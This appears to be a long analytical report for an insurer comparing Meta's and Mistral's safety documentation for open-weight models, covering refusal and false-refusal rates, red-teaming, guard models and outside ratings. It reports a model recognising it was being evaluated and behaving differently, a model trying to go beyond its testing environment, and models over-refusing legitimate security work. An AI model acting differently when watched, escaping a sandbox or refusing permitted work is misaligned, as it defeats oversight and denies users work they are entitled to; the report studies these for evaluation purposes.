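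In its Llama 3 weapons study, Meta writes that the teams used "Llama 3 models" but does not specify whether those versions had been through safety tuning. If they had, the model may have refused to help, which would have left the plans no better even if it knew a great deal. Meta's conclusion is much stronger if it tested a version without refusals.

### Llama 4 and the version tested

Llama 4 raised doubts about whether Meta had tested the released models at all. Fortune reported that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to obtain benchmark scores. A practitioner who chose Llama 4 for those scores would have downloaded a different version from the one tested.

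Meta was also accused of training on the test questions. Fortune (2026) quotes a former Meta AI executive who called this "simply not true" in April 2025. Even if he was right, his denial does not show that the published scores came from the version people can download.

The disputed Llama 4 scores measured capability, but safety results can also mislead if the tested model differs from the released one. A version tuned for conversation, for example, may refuse more or fewer requests than the released version. Developers could show which version they tested by publishing a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, for each file. The insurer could then compute the checksums of its own download and compare them.

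### The Muse Spark report

Meta's reporting became much more detailed with Muse Spark, its closed model of April 2026. The 158-page *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* names the commercial models it compares and directly addresses the point Bowen and colleagues raised. Meta assessed the chemical and biological risk as "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. For some tests, Meta used a "helpful-only" version, which had not had alignment training and so showed what the model could do without refusals.

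The report distinguishes Muse Spark from Meta AI, the product built on it, which adds a system prompt and other protections. Muse Spark wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 30.3% for the default version of Meta AI and 17.6% for the version that reasons before answering. The reasoning version of Meta AI was less sycophantic than the model alone, with a rate of 50.1% against 62.9%.

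In one of its most favourable results, Meta reports that Muse Spark refused 98.0% of dangerous requests on the biology benchmark BioTIER, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4. According to a note under the table, Meta ran this and similar refusal tests on the deployed system. A person who downloaded the weights would not receive that system, and could not assume that the weights alone would refuse at the same rate.

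Meta also reports unfavourable results. Muse Spark complied with 26.0% of harmful tasks on AgentHarm, a test of models that use tools, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being evaluated more often than any other model the group had seen. In Meta's own checks, the model's output expressed this suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal ones, and Meta found evidence that the suspicion affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. Meta would have had trouble producing these results if it had done little testing, and would have left them out if it were concerned only with appearances.

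The report is less informative about everyday content than the Llama 3 paper. Meta writes that it tested Meta AI across many languages and categories of harm, but it gives no quantitative results for these tests and says only that the product met internal thresholds. Meta also withholds details of its chemical and biological safeguards to avoid weakening them, which is reasonable but means outsiders have to take more on trust.

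### From Muse Spark to the open models

When Meta introduced its safety reports, it wrote that they should explain its release decisions and admit where its evaluations fell short. The reports are part of Meta's own framework, and the company has declined to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models. In the April report, Meta also promised more reports if it released different versions with distinct risks or deployed the model in substantially different settings.

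Meta published reports on at least two later versions of Muse Spark that it ran on its own computers. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several copies of the model work together, and repeats only the tests most relevant to that version. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* followed in July, when outside developers gained API access to the model. The risk rating was again high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them.

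Muse Glimmer, the smaller model distilled from Muse Spark, also went through reinforcement learning, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. It runs without Meta AI's protections, so it needs its own safety results. Its model card also needs checking against the files, because the same text appears in arpecious's *Optime 30B*, a Hugging Face upload under another name, and a copied card does not prove that the weights beside it are the ones Meta released.

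When Meta released Glimmer, it also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on 10 August. Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, with the extra safety training that its PyTorch team described. Meta may have spent some of the intervening nine weeks on that training, but the dates alone don't establish how much.

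It is unclear whether Meta has published an evaluation report for 1.2 or for the open release, as the reports for 1.0 and 1.1 describe earlier versions. Meta announced that the model had met its release thresholds. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* mentions strong built-in safeguards, but accounts like this relay Meta's statement and add no independent evidence. A report could still follow, since Meta dated the one for Muse Spark 28 April, about three weeks after the launch.

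The older reports are a poor substitute because they are based on the assumption that users can't access the weights, which is no longer true. In April, Meta used this assumption to justify leaving out malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove a model's safeguards. Meta also relied on detecting persistent misuse, which it can't do when the model runs on other people's computers. If version 1.2 is at least as capable as its predecessors, Meta needed another reason to consider an open release acceptable.

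The extra training may have made the safeguards hard to remove, which Meta could show by reporting its own attempts to remove them. Or Meta may have judged that the model adds little to what attackers can already download. The April report gives some support to the second explanation. On tasks related to biological weapons, an unnamed open-weight model scored 56.3 and Muse Spark 50.0, and on carrying out an attack both scored 92.0. But on chemical weapons, Muse Spark scored higher, at 66.7 to 53.3.

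The false refusal rate is probably the most important missing number for the insurer. Muse Spark refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions before the additional safety training, and Meta found with both Llama Guard 3 and Meta AI that extra protection often led to more refusals of legitimate requests. If Meta has published no rate for the open version, the insurer will have to measure it with questions from its own claims staff.

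## What Mistral has published about its open models

Mistral's safety documents are less detailed than Meta's, partly because Mistral believes whoever deploys a model should choose its controls. The insurer therefore has to find out what Mistral did to each model and which controls it left for the insurer to add.

### Mistral 7B and its optional safety prompt

Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023 through a peer-to-peer download. Paul Röttger, a model safety researcher, soon posted about the harmful answers it gave. According to 404 Media's *260 million AI company releases chatbot that gives detailed instructions on murder*, Mistral later added a note to the release page. In the note, Mistral called the instruct model a quick demonstration that the base model was easy to fine-tune, and stated that it "does not have any moderation mechanism". This was candid, but anyone who downloaded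 the model before Mistral added the note did so without this warning.

*Mistral 7B* (2023) introduced a system prompt that tells the model to answer within certain guardrails. With this prompt, the instruct model refused every harmful question in a test set. Mistral also measured the prompt's effect on answer quality using MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10. The average score over ten runs was 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's, and 6.38 with the one Meta wrote for Llama 2.

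Mistral measured the 100% refusal rate with the prompt and gives no rate without it, so a reader can't tell how much the training contributed. The test was also small, so the model may still fail on requests outside it. The paper gives a single example on false refusals, in which Mistral 7B correctly answered "How to kill a linux process" and Llama 2 Chat 13B declined.

Customers of Mistral's hosted service could turn on guardrails with a setting called safe_prompt. In a January 2024 entry in its *Changelog* (2026), Mistral admitted that its documentation had wrongly called the setting safe_mode. Until that month, the service had also silently ignored any setting it did not recognise, so a customer who followed the documentation would probably have received answers without the guardrails.

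### From Mixtral to Mistral Large 3

In December 2023 and April 2024, Mistral released two models in the Mixtral line, which Meta included in its prompt-injection tests.

When Mistral released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, it said it had fine-tuned the model to be more cautious, make fewer false statements and admit when it lacked the information to answer, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *Mistral Large 2*. This is alignment effort too, and it may matter more to an insurer than refusals do, since claims staff are more likely to be misled about a policy clause than to ask for help with a weapon. The quoted passage gives no error rate from before or after the tuning.

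In November 2024, Mistral (2024) called system-level guardrails critical and released the classifier that moderated its own chat product, which sorts text into nine categories. In March 2026, it added guardrails that customers can set for each request. These check only the user's input and block a request before it reaches the model. On an internal test set, Mistral reports a precision of 0.8 to 1.0, meaning that at least 80% of the messages the classifier flags are violations, and a recall of 0.7 to 1.0, meaning that it misses up to 30% of violations. The insurer can't use these tools because they run on Mistral's servers.

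Mistral Large 3 followed in December 2025. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* says that Mistral trained it on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 processors. This is one of the few countable inputs in the public record, but it covers all of the training and doesn't show how much went to safety. Mistral's legal site also has a documentation file for Large 3, which the insurer should read before sending Mistral any questions.

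Mistral deprecated Large 3 on 31 October 2026 and now recommends Large 4 for new projects. Downloaded copies of Large 3 will keep working, but Mistral's newest safety claims are about a different model.

### The 96.6% refusal rate of Mistral Large 4

Mistral's most prominent safety claim for Large 4 is a refusal rate of 96.6%, which it says is the highest of any open model. Press accounts differ on what the number measures. News.at describes it as the share of malicious cyberattack requests the model refuses. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes it as an average over harmful requests in three public benchmarks: JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The second description is more specific and therefore probably more reliable. If it is right, the figure covers many kinds of harm rather than cyberattacks alone,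 because all three benchmarks do.

An average can also hide a weak result. If Mistral weighted the three benchmarks equally, its score on any one of them could be as low as 89.8%, with perfect scores on the other two. Large 4 would then have failed to refuse at most 10.2% of harmful tasks on AgentHarm, while Meta reported that Muse Spark complied with 26.0%. Mistral's result looks better, but the companies may have used different instructions, tools and scoring rules.

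Outsiders can repeat the test because the benchmarks are public. To reproduce the figure exactly, they would also need to know the number of prompts and the judge, the person or model that classifies answers as refusals. An answer that opens with a warning and then gives the instructions may pass with one judge and fail with another. Neither press account includes these details or information on whether Mistral tested the weights alone or its hosted service. Mistral warns that the hosted service's safeguards don't carry over to a downloaded copy. If those safeguards were on during the test, the insurer's copy may refuse less often.

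The insurer also needs the false refusal rate. Mistral claims that its safeguards distinguish defensive from offensive security work, but a high refusal rate on harmful requests can't establish that. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* (the model's nickname) provides some indirect evidence. It reports that the October preview solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions, so the preview can have refused at most about three. This is encouraging for security teams, but it is little evidence of how the model handles questions on burns or staged car accidents.

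### Testing before the release

Mistral had outsiders test Large 4 between the preview on 6 October and the release of the weights on 29 October. According to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state institutions red-teamed the same model with limited moderation and extended cyber capabilities. This partly meets Bowen and colleagues' call for testing before safeguards are applied.

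Mistral also continued the model's reinforcement learning during those three weeks, so the partners may have tested an earlier version than the one people downloaded, unless Mistral repeated the tests at the end. UA.News' *Mistral releases Large 4 for cybersecurity* reports the company's statement that refining the model after testing with governments and businesses improved its performance. An account of which failures the testers found and which ones Mistral fixed would be better evidence of safety work.

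Mistral did make one finding public when Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, as Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports. He said Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it. The remark is modest evidence of effort, because a company that had done no such testing would have had nothing to report. It would be stronger evidence if Mistral had explained what the model tried to do and how often.

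At least four versions of Large 4 appear in these accounts, and evidence about one may not apply to another:

| Version | What Mistral has reported | Test set and sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Preview of 6 October | Solved 93% of Cybench | 40 exercises |
| Less restricted version for red-teaming | Testing helped to refine the release | Not in the press accounts |
| Weights released on 29 October | Refused 96.6% of harmful requests on average | Three public benchmarks; number of prompts not in the press accounts |
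| Specialised variant | Selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense, have access | Not in the press accounts |

### Shieldstral, a guard model

Mistral's best-documented safety work is Shieldstral, a separate guard model with 3 billion parameters, released with open weights in August 2026. It runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor, so the insurer could use it without sending files anywhere.

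Shieldstral has no fixed list of harms, unlike Llama Guard 3. It answers a yes-or-no question that the operator writes. As Mistral explains in its technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), each input has an instruction that sets the context and strictness, the question itself, and the content to judge. The content can be a user's prompt, a model's answer, both together, or an image. The insurer might ask, "Does this answer advise the claimant to stop medical treatment?" The model produces a raw score *y* for "yes" and *n* for "no", and a formula turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

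*s* = e^(*y*) / (e^(*y*) + e^(*n*))

This is the same function that turns a reward model's two scores into a predicted preference. By default Shieldstral flags anything that scores above 0.5, but an operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold.

Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million examples. Of these, 45.2 million came from public text datasets and 4.5 million included images. For the remaining 4.4 million, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that each broke one policy but not a closely related one. Mistral then paired each rewritten text with two questions, one whose correct answer was "yes" and one whose correct answer was "no". The total overstates the labelling work because Mistral paired each text with several questions and added reworded copies of some examples.

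The main results use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only when both are perfect. Shieldstral averaged 84.9% on the text benchmarks, level with OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives 69.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. On policies written to differ from those in training, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and the OpenAI model 94.1%. It did worse on RTP-LX, a test of toxic prompts in 28 languages, scoring 70.3% against 86.1% for an NVIDIA guard model. Mistral names every benchmark, gives its sample size (from 100 to 42,239), and takes the right answers from the datasets' own labels. Anyone can therefore re-run the tests on the published weights, which makes these claims much easier to check than the 96.6% figure.

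A good F1 score can still mean many false alarms. On a validation set of closely related policies, the final Shieldstral model had a precision of 92.0% and a recall of 85.7%. About 62% of the examples in that set were violations, which implies that the model wrongly flagged roughly one in eight of the others. If only 10 of 1,000 claims messages broke the insurer's policy, a model with the same error rates would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 120 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be much lower, because Mistral filled the set with near misses and most claims messages don't come close to a violation. The insurer can measure it only by running Shieldstral on its own messages.

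Mistral warns in the *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* model card that disguised text and very long documents make the model less reliable, and a claims file can be very long. Shieldstral could also help the insurer compare Llama with Mistral Large by judging whether their answers are refusals. It scored 94.6% on this task on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution.

The project is good evidence that Mistral has people working seriously on moderation. But it doesn't change the weights of Large 4, and the results for Shieldstral can't substitute for tests of Large 4.

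### The case for leaving control to deployers

Mistral has a strong argument for keeping some controls outside the model. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. If a developer trains one response to that content into the weights, that response will be wrong for one of these services, and the developer knows less about either than the people who run them. The Decoder describes the effects of a badly fitted filter in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which automatically sent 8 to 9% of tasks to a weaker model. A medical physicist called Fable 5 unusable because his work often includes the word "nuclear".

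The argument is strongest in cybersecurity. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real by attacking their own software, and a filter may not be able to tell their requests from a criminal's. The criminal can try to trick the model into complying, while a defender who follows the rules loses the tool. Mistral says that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on Cybench because they refused to do the exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports a similar result from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Astra scored 0% on one security test, while Mistral's preview scored 82%. Astra did better than the preview on the other two parts of the same index, so its 0% is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill.

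Mistral adds that losing access to a model during an incident can itself be a security risk. European customers have some reason to worry about this, since iXBT reported that the United States temporarily restricted distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the insurer runs a copy on its own server, no one else can switch it off.

### What a deployer would need to know

This argument applies to deployers who want controls, but not to people who download the model to do harm and will leave the controls out. Stock acknowledged this when the weights came out, saying that open release protects users from a shutdown but also lets anyone use the model.

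Even for a responsible deployer, the argument works only with good documentation. The insurer would need to know where the model fails without added controls. An average refusal rate of 96.6% does not show whether the failures were spread evenly or concentrated in a topic such as fraud, which the insurer's staff discuss every day. The insurer would also need to know which system prompt and filters were on during the test, so that it could reproduce them or allow for their absence. The mix-up over safe_prompt shows how a control can fail because of one wrong word in the instructions.

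The false refusal rate matters more under Mistral's approach, because a guard model can block bad answers but can't supply a good answer when the main model refuses to give one. If Large 4 declines to discuss burns, the insurer will have to change the system prompt or train the model further. A developer that wants deployers to set the limits should therefore release a fairly permissive model and publish how often it refuses legitimate requests. Mistral advertises the highest refusal rate among open models, which is a little odd given its approach.

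Controls also need maintenance. Mistral adjusts its safeguards using data from live monitoring, according to iXBT, but these adjustments don't reach downloaded copies. A bank with its own security team can probably keep its controls up to date by testing regularly. A regional insurer could add controls too, but it is more likely to keep the default settings, so the behaviour Mistral trained into the weights matters a great deal to it.

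### The two companies' documents side by side

For the models of 2023 and 2024, Meta's documentation is clearly fuller:

| Subject | Llama 3 | Mistral's releases, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tuning | Methods described at length; number of examples not given | Mistral 7B: no moderation mechanism. Large 2: tuned to admit uncertainty; amount not given |
| Harmful requests | Violation rates in charts, from private prompts | Mistral 7B: 100% refused with the optional prompt |
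| False refusals | Rates in charts | Mistral 7B: one example |
| Red-teaming | Attack methods and early failures; no hours or success rates | None in the Mistral 7B paper |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Public cyber tests and two studies with human participants | None in the Mistral 7B paper |
| Guard model | Llama Guard 3, with open weights | Hosted classifier |

The gap is narrower for the models of October 2026. Meta's reports on Muse Spark are far more detailed than the accounts of Large 4, but they describe earlier versions that Meta ran on its own computers. Mistral's main figure is poorly specified, but it applies to the release that people can download.

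| Subject | Muse Spark Open | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training shortly before release | Additional safety training; amount not given | Three more weeks of reinforcement learning; share for safety not given |
| Harmful requests | Meta states that it met release thresholds; detailed figures cover earlier versions | 96.6% refused on average, on three public benchmarks |
| False refusals | 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions, for the April model | No rate in the press accounts; about 3 of 40 Cybench exercises at most, for the preview |
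| Outside testers | Apollo Research, for the April model | Security companies, partners and state institutions, for a less restricted version |
| Protection on the developer's servers | Does not come with the weights | Does not come with the weights; Shieldstral is a separate download |

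## Outside ratings of the two companies' disclosure and safety practice

The insurer can also consult outside ratings of both companies. Academics from Stanford and other universities score how much AI companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades their safety practices. Both place Meta above Mistral. A smaller European database records what developers leave out of individual releases.

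### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model and its release, and what happens once people use it. Each has a definition, notes on what counts as a sufficient answer, and an example. To earn the point for hardware, for instance, a company must give the number and type of processors that trained the model in question, not just describe the hardware it generally uses.

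The researchers ask each company to submit a report that addresses the indicators, then work with the company to clarify its answers. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies, and seven, including Meta, submitted reports. Mistral had written its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled one from public documents. They also used an AI agent to look for material they had missed, and checked its findings by hand.

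| | 2024 score | 2025 score | Model scored in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Llama 4 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Mistral Medium 3 |
| Average of all companies | 58 | 41 | |

These falls are hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, explains that they added new topics and made several old indicators harder to meet. A company could therefore have lost points even if it published the same information in both years. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution in comparing the two years for this reason.

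The new indicators probably don't explain all of the decline. Of the nine companies that appeared in both editions, IBM and Writer improved considerably under the new rules, and four of the seven that fell lost fewer than ten points.

Mistral's decision not to submit a report may also have lowered its score. In 2024, companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, an opportunity Mistral passed up in 2025. But Anthropic stopped submitting a report too, and its score fell only five points, presumably because the researchers could find much more in its public documents than in Mistral's.

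A bigger problem for anyone interested in Mistral's open models is that the researchers scored Medium 3, whose weights Mistral never released, and so counted the company among the closed developers. Medium 3 scored 0 for open weights and on two indicators about its size and architecture, which people can usually read from a downloaded model's files. An open model might have gained Mistral about three points, which would still have left it well below Meta.

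### Fifteen indicators on alignment work

The total score is a poor guide to alignment effort because every indicator has the same weight. A company earns as much for reporting how much water it used in training as for publishing its risk evaluations. Fifteen of the indicators deal with how a company organised its training or handled risks, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Medium 3 no points on any of them:

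| What the company must disclose | Number of indicators | Mistral Medium 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and staff allocated to each team | 2 | 0 |
| Training stages, the aim of each, and the capabilities targeted in post-training | 3 | 0 |
| Risks considered, test results, and the means to repeat the tests | 3 | 0 |
| Outside evaluators and paid risk testers | 2 | 0 |
| Safety measures in post-training, the risks they address, their effect, and the means to check it | 4 | 0 |
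| Thresholds at which a risk would delay or block release | 1 | 0 |

Several of these are requests for exactly what the insurer wants to know. The researchers' invented sample answer on compute assigns 15% to safety and 60% to pretraining. Their sample answer on safety measures reports how often attacks succeeded before and after post-training, the comparison Bowen and colleagues recommended.

Meta's results on the same indicators are in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. The insurer should read them before concluding that Meta is more open about safety, because Meta's total of 31 could include any score from 0 to 15 on these items. Meta earned the point for disclosing how it acquires training data by listing public data, licensed data and information from its own products. Mistral, which says on its help pages, "We do not communicate on our training datasets," scored 0 on that indicator.

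A company can score zero even when it has disclosed something relevant. Mistral had publicly committed to testing its models for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material and to using the findings in further training. The researchers gave no point for this because Mistral didn't describe a specific safety measure. They also gave no credit for the harm categories in Mistral's moderation service, because those are not a list of the risks Mistral considered when developing Medium 3.

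A point also doesn't always mean that the company did any work. A company can earn the points for safety measures by stating that it takes none. Mistral's admission that Mistral 7B had no moderation mechanism might have come close to earning such a point.

Wan and colleagues found that none of the companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test questions. That information would have helped settle the accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark answers.

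### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge safety practice as well as disclosure. The summer edition, published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public evidence until 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey on subjects such as safety teams, outside testing and whistleblower protection. Five companies, including Meta, answered the survey, but Mistral did not.

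Seven researchers and governance specialists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, then graded the companies. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. With an A worth 4 and an F worth 0, the institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Domain | Main evidence | Meta | Mistral |
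|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing | D+ | F |
| Safety frameworks | Published rules for identifying and limiting severe risks | C− | F |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, safeguards, incidents, military use | D− | F |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling future systems | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure; whistleblowing | D+ | F |
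| Information sharing | System prompts, voluntary commitments, public policy | D+ | D− |
| Overall | Average of the six domains | D+ (1.32) | F (0.33) |

Risk assessment is probably the most relevant domain for the insurer's question about effort. The evidence sheet lists only "Not Mentioned" for Mistral Large 3 under biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, while it describes Meta's tests of Muse Spark before and after safeguards. The panel still found gaps in Meta's work, including a lack of manipulation tests. It also noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. Meta had run such trials for Llama 3, so it seems to have done less on this point for the newer model.

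On safety frameworks, the panel credited Meta with strong analysis of how attackers might use its models but criticised it for not disclosing its thresholds and for giving its board no power over release decisions. Mistral had signed general commitments but had no framework for the panel to assess.

The other grades have less to do with how a downloaded model will behave. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, yet governance counts as much towards the overall grade as risk assessment. One reviewer of current harms mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, which reflects on the company but is little evidence of how it trains its language models. Mistral's F for current harms is more relevant because the panel had noticed Mistral's poor results on safety benchmarks.

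The Stanford-led team scored Meta's open Llama 4 against a closed Mistral model, while the institute graded Meta on the closed Muse Spark and Mistral on the open Large 3, so neither rating compares open-weight models from both companies. Llama 3 appears in neither edition, and both editions predate Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4.

No newer edition of either index fills that gap. In October 2026, Exame still treated the 2025 transparency index as the latest, and the Future of Life Institute's home page lists no safety index after the summer edition. The institute publishes two editions a year, so the next may cover the October releases.

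### Mistral's objection

Mistral told the French news agency AFP that the institute's criteria were designed for closed models and penalise open-weight ones. It gave its usual reason, that companies using an open-weight model can calibrate it and add their own controls. It also said that it complies with the EU's AI law. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral many times but that, unlike most companies, it had not even answered the questionnaire.

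We can partly test the objection, because AFP notes that three other companies in the ranking also publish many open-weight models:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− | C− | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

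Mistral has a point in that all four did badly and failed risk assessment. A few indicators also suit hosted services better. One is whether the developer stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to enforce once people have the weights.

But a penalty for open weights can't explain why Mistral came below the other three. Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta on current harms. Most of what the panel found missing doesn't depend on how a company distributes its models. Mistral could publish a safety framework, or the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, and still release its weights. In the transparency index, open-weight developers scored higher than closed ones on average, and IBM earned 95 points with an open-weight model.

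The institute's reply doesn't fully explain the grade either. Alibaba also ignored the survey, yet it scored almost exactly the same as Z.ai, which answered it. This is only one pair of companies, but it suggests that ignoring the survey was not enough on its own to put Mistral last. Completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so ignoring it does directly lower a company's score somewhat. Mistral probably lost more by giving up the chance to tell the panel about work it hadn't published.

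### What is missing from Mistral Large 3's release

The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) lists what an outsider can and cannot obtain, but gives no overall grade. The weights are available, but the index's researchers found no information about the pretraining or fine-tuning data, no training code, no scientific paper and no datasheet (a document that describes a dataset). They say the model card mostly covers how to run the model.

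The missing fine-tuning data matters most to the insurer because it would show how many examples dealt with harmful requests and whether any resembled questions from claims staff. Without the training code or a paper, the insurer also can't work out the order or purpose of the training stages.

The entry's model card link leads to a model by another company, MiniMax, so the insurer should check its judgement of the card against Mistral's own page. The entry also says there is no information on hardware, although NVIDIA has published the number and type of processors that trained Large 3.

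Llama 3 would do better on documentation by the same checklist because Meta published a long technical paper, but outsiders can't obtain its training data either. This is normal among prominent open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires for a model to count as open source. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together.

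### What a low score can mean

A low score might mean that a company did little safety work. Mistral's poor benchmark results point that way, and they did not depend on what it chose to disclose. But these results are evidence about behaviour, which a deliberately permissive policy could also explain.

Alternatively, the company may have done the work and kept it private. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies report about themselves. Silence should count less against a developer that would have been silent anyway. Mistral says it keeps its datasets and training methods proprietary. Suppose, for illustration, that it would withhold details of its training stages 90% of the time after extensive work and 98% of the time after limited work. If it withheld them, an insurer that began with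 even odds would put the probability of limited work at only 52%.

That excuse is weaker for risk evaluations, because Mistral could publish safety test results without revealing how it trained the model, and good results would help it win customers. So its silence about them is stronger evidence of limited testing than its silence about data. But some of this evidence is out of date, because Mistral released Shieldstral and had outsiders red-team Large 4 after the institute stopped collecting evidence in June.

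A company can also score poorly because it disagrees with the raters about what a developer owes the public. The institute's indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and the panel criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI. Mistral also believes that deployers should choose their own controls. An insurer choosing a claims assistant may agree with Mistral on either point, and its choice hardly depends on Mistral's view of the risks of advanced AI.

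The individual indicators are more useful to the insurer than the grades. The insurer could send Mistral the 15 indicators on alignment work as a questionnaire and offer to keep the answers confidential, since Mistral may tell a prospective customer things it won't publish. If Mistral still refused, protecting trade secrets would be a less convincing explanation, and the insurer would have more reason to suspect that Mistral had little to report.

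## Testing the released model's behaviour

Even if Mistral never answers the questionnaire, the insurer has the weights and can test both models itself. Good behaviour is weak evidence of how much work a developer did, but the model's behaviour is what the insurer's staff will experience every day. Independent researchers have also tested Llama and Mistral models, and knowing how a fair comparison works will help the insurer judge their results.

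### Setting up a fair comparison

The insurer should test the exact files it plans to use. A model's name is not enough to identify them, because other organisations train popular models further and release the results under similar names. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study, compared Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with a version that DeepSeek had trained further on answers from its own reasoning model. Under one type of attack, the original gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of harmful requests and DeepSeek's version to 58.6%, although Meta's safety work on the original was the same in both cases.

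The insurer must also decide how precisely to store the weights. Llama 3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and at four bits the model needs about 35 gigabytes. This rounds the weights, which can change some answers, so the insurer should test the quantised copy if it plans to run that copy.

Each model needs its own chat template, but the choice of system prompt is harder. A fair solution is to run each model twice, once with the system prompt its developer recommends and once with the insurer's own draft for claims staff. The second run is closer to what staff will see. If the insurer plans to add a guard model, it should test both models with and without the guard model.

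Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which makes a test easier to repeat but can miss answers that users will sometimes get. Li and colleagues used the settings each developer suggests, which makes sense for a model that will run with those settings in practice. They also capped answers at 8,192 tokens, because most responses in safety tests are fairly short. The insurer should choose a similarly generous limit, since a judge may pass an answer that was cut off just before it became harmful.

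Testing each prompt only once can still miss a failure. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) warn in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study by the network company Cisco, that a prompt that fails to draw a harmful answer the first time may succeed when sent again. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 5% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 attempts is 64%.

The harmful prompts should reflect what could go wrong in a claims department, such as a request to invent symptoms or to reveal another claimant's medical history. The insurer should pair each one with a legitimate prompt on a similar subject, such as a question about how investigators recognise a staged accident. The test set should include long claims files and every language the insurer's staff use. Whoever writes the prompts should finish before seeing either model's answers, because they could easily keep adding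 prompts that expose the weaknesses of whichever model they tried first.

### Judging the answers

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so most researchers have another language model judge them. The judge needs a written rule for difficult cases, and the choice of rule can change the result. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the final answer or the reasoning before it contained harmful content. Under this rule, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a failure rate of 21.88% on one benchmark, compared with 13.30% for final answers alone. An insurer that shows its staff only final answers would probably care more about the second figure.

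Judges can also be inconsistent. Li and colleagues had a guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, classify each response nine times and took the majority verdict. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to help spread fake news. The judge rated its reasoning safe about 80% of the time, "controversial" about 10%, and unsafe about 10%. A majority vote removes most of this random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

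People therefore need to check the judge. Two of the insurer's staff could independently read every answer it flags and a random sample of those it passes, without knowing which model wrote them. They could also give the judge 100 answers that people have already labelled as violations and count how many it misses.

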